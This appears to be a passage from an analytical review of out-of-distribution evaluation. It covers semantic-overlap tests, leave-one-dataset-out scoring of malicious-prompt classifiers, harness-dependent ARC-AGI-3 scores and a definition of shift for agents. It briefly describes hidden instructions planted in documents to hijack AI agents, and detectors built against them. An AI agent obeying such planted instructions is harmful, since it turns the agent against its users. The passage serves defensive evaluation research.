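They count the data as OOD for a model if the upper 95% confidence limit on r_m is at most 5%. In the reported case, 49 of 50 models met this condition, and they infer that at least 89% of comparable models would. A further statistical test did not distinguish the training collection's pairs from the benchmark's, so they extend the conclusion to the benchmark.

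This is a serious attempt to measure overlap, but low overlap doesn't necessarily mean a different distribution. Hospital A's held-out X-rays have no exact match among its training X-rays, yet both come from the same distribution, P. The matches Lin and colleagues look for are in meaning, which is better than looking for exact copies, but their result depends on how loosely they define a match. The 89% figure also assumes that the 50 models are independent draws from a population. Models that share public training collections are not, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

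Lin and colleagues can't calculate r_m for closed models, so they test whether each one does worse on the flagged pairs than on the ID pairs. Every closed model did, by amounts within the range for open models. They take this as evidence that the flagged pairs are OOD for closed models too.

This second step is still circular. If a closed model had done equally well on both sets, the same test would have given no reason to call the data OOD for that model. The drop therefore can't be both the proof that the data is OOD and the finding that models do badly on OOD data. The similar size of the drops doesn't help much, because a small, half-hidden traffic light is hard for any model to find, whatever it trained on. A better test would train two models that differ only in whether their data includes labelled examples of such objects, much as Koh and colleagues did with wheat.

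The scores are still informative, because the pairs were selected using CLIP and BLIP-2, and a closed model could have done well on them. Most of the ten models Lin and colleagues tested were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard pairs than on in-distribution ones, and GPT-4o was 26% less accurate. Two open models detected fewer than half of the hard objects. This is good evidence that these models, all much weaker than those of late 2026, often missed incidental objects.

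Lin and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. For three of them, accuracy rose by about 10% on the hard pairs and stayed level or rose slightly on the ID pairs. If a drop in performance defines a shift, adding one sentence to the prompt made the same photographs less OOD for these models.

### Holding out prompts or whole datasets

Researchers who don't know what a large model was trained on can still control the training data for anything they build on top of it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information or hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. The classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious.

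The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of malicious prompts a classifier catches against the share of benign prompts it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

Using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, and 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and trained on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier then ranked 8.8% of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.4% under ordinary cross-validation.

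One cause of the gap is that the source of a prompt often reveals its label. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising, say, the format of a collection of office emails, without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Single-label datasets don't account for the whole gap, though, because it still averaged 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with both kinds of prompt.

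The fall of 0.084 can have causes other than such shortcuts. Holding out a dataset may also remove the only examples of some type of attack, so the classifier loses relevant training data along with the shortcut. The AUC of 0.912 also pools scores from a different classifier for each held-out dataset. If some of these classifiers give generally higher scores than others, the pooled AUC can fall even though each one ranks prompts well. Pooling is hard to avoid because a dataset with one label has no AUC of its own. But for the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin also compared accuracy one dataset at a time and found gaps from 1.2 to 25.4 points.

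What is held out determines which target distribution the score describes. Holding out prompts estimates performance on new prompts from the same sources, while holding out datasets estimates it on new sources. Every dataset with a given type of attack could also be held out. For the pneumonia model, the equivalent options are holding out images, patients or hospitals. No option is right for every purpose, but a company that will face attackers it has never seen should give more weight to the 0.912 from held-out datasets than to the 0.996 from held-out prompts. When datasets are held out, the effective sample size is closer to 17 datasets than to 105,000 prompts.

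Even in this test, a "new" dataset is held out only from the classifier's training, which is the part Fomin controlled. The datasets are public, so Llama may have seen some of them in pretraining.

### One model, two harnesses

With a system that acts over many steps, the software around the model also affects what it receives. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A program called a harness runs each game, passes the model's moves to it, and decides how much of the earlier play the model can still see. At step t, the model's input is

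xₜ = h(everything the model has observed, thought and done so far),

where h is the harness. A new harness therefore changes the distribution of inputs even if the games stay the same.

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every setting in the table.

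| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness even changes how much the reasoning setting affects scores, which varied by 45 points across settings with the Standard harness but by only about 3 points with the other one.

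Comparing scores from different harnesses can be badly misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still large, but it is about 55 points instead of 92.

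OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. According to OpenAI, its models train with both features and use them in its products. If so, the Standard harness, which lacks both, creates conditions unlike those of training, and one could say that it tests the model out of distribution. But losing information could lower the score without any shift, just as a person who forgot every plan after each move would play worse. The scores don't separate the effect of unfamiliar conditions from the effect of lost information. Training a model under the Standard harness and then comparing its scores under the two harnesses would help separate them.

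ARC Prize responds that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The other harness lets a model use the features its developer designed for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. Both are reasonable, but the same interface isn't equally familiar to every model. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with using one ID test set for models with different training data. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores and label the conditions for each.

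### Definitions for agents

An agent is a system in which a model can search for information, use tools and take several steps towards a goal. Wang and colleagues argue that such systems need a different account of shift, because existing methods all respond to a shift by adjusting the model. They define the inputs that adjustment could ever handle as

R_ε(Θ) = {x : some θ in Θ gives an expected loss of at most ε on x},

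where Θ contains every setting of the model's parameters that practical training could reach. They place two kinds of input outside this set. Some require facts that neither the training data nor the new inputs contain, such as yesterday's news or a private document. Others require exact calculation beyond what a network can learn to do. A system with search and tools can handle some of these inputs as well, which Wang and colleagues admit is true by construction.

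When diagnostic criteria change, as they did for diabetes in 1997, an agent that looks up the current criteria might give the right label when its underlying model alone would not. Wang and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that test the whole system.

R_ε(Θ) is also defined by performance, but it is less circular than a definition based on a single model's score, because an input is outside the set only if every feasible model fails on it. Deciding which models are feasible is difficult. Wang and colleagues deliberately define "feasible" loosely, and they only sketch the argument that some inputs are outside the set. The sketch is convincing for recent facts and private documents, but less so for calculation, where the limit depends on how large a network one allows.

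They raise seven objections to their own position. One is that larger models will solve the problem. They reply that scaling can't supply facts from after training. Another is that agents fail in new ways, by retrieving the wrong document or building on an early mistake. They concede part of this, but note that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output, whereas they have nothing to check when a model confidently gives a false answer. They also withdraw an earlier claim that the agent approach includes all existing methods, because an agent can't retrain its model during a task.

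Another objection is that Wang and colleagues have only renamed retrieval and tool use. They respond by defining agentic systems narrowly. Such a system must diagnose whether and how an input is OOD, choose between at least two responses, at least one of which uses an outside resource, and check its output and try again if the check fails. They accept that many well-known systems don't meet all of these conditions, so the success of those systems is only indirect evidence for the proposal.

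The problem that P is unknown returns in the diagnosis step. Wang and colleagues say that an agent needs only usable signs that it is handling an input badly. This again defines shift relative to the model, and Li and colleagues' criticism applies to it, because a model can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

Retrieval also adds to what can shift, because the documents an agent finds become part of its input. Its answers may change when a website or a search index changes, even if the patients stay the same. An attacker may also plant instructions in a document, one of the attacks that Fomin's classifiers are meant to detect. A threat model for an agent would have to list which sources it can read, who can edit them and which tools it can use. Wang and colleagues doubt that any list fixed in advance can cover open-ended use. Such a list can't cover everything,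 but a hospital could at least test a claim with stated limits.

Wang and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks label each test item with the training stage for which it is OOD, and separate items that a better model could solve from those that need outside help. While the training data stays private, only the developer can check the training-stage label. Outsiders can sometimes check whether an item needs outside help. For example, a question about an unpredictable event that happened after a model's training ended needs outside information, whatever the training data contained.
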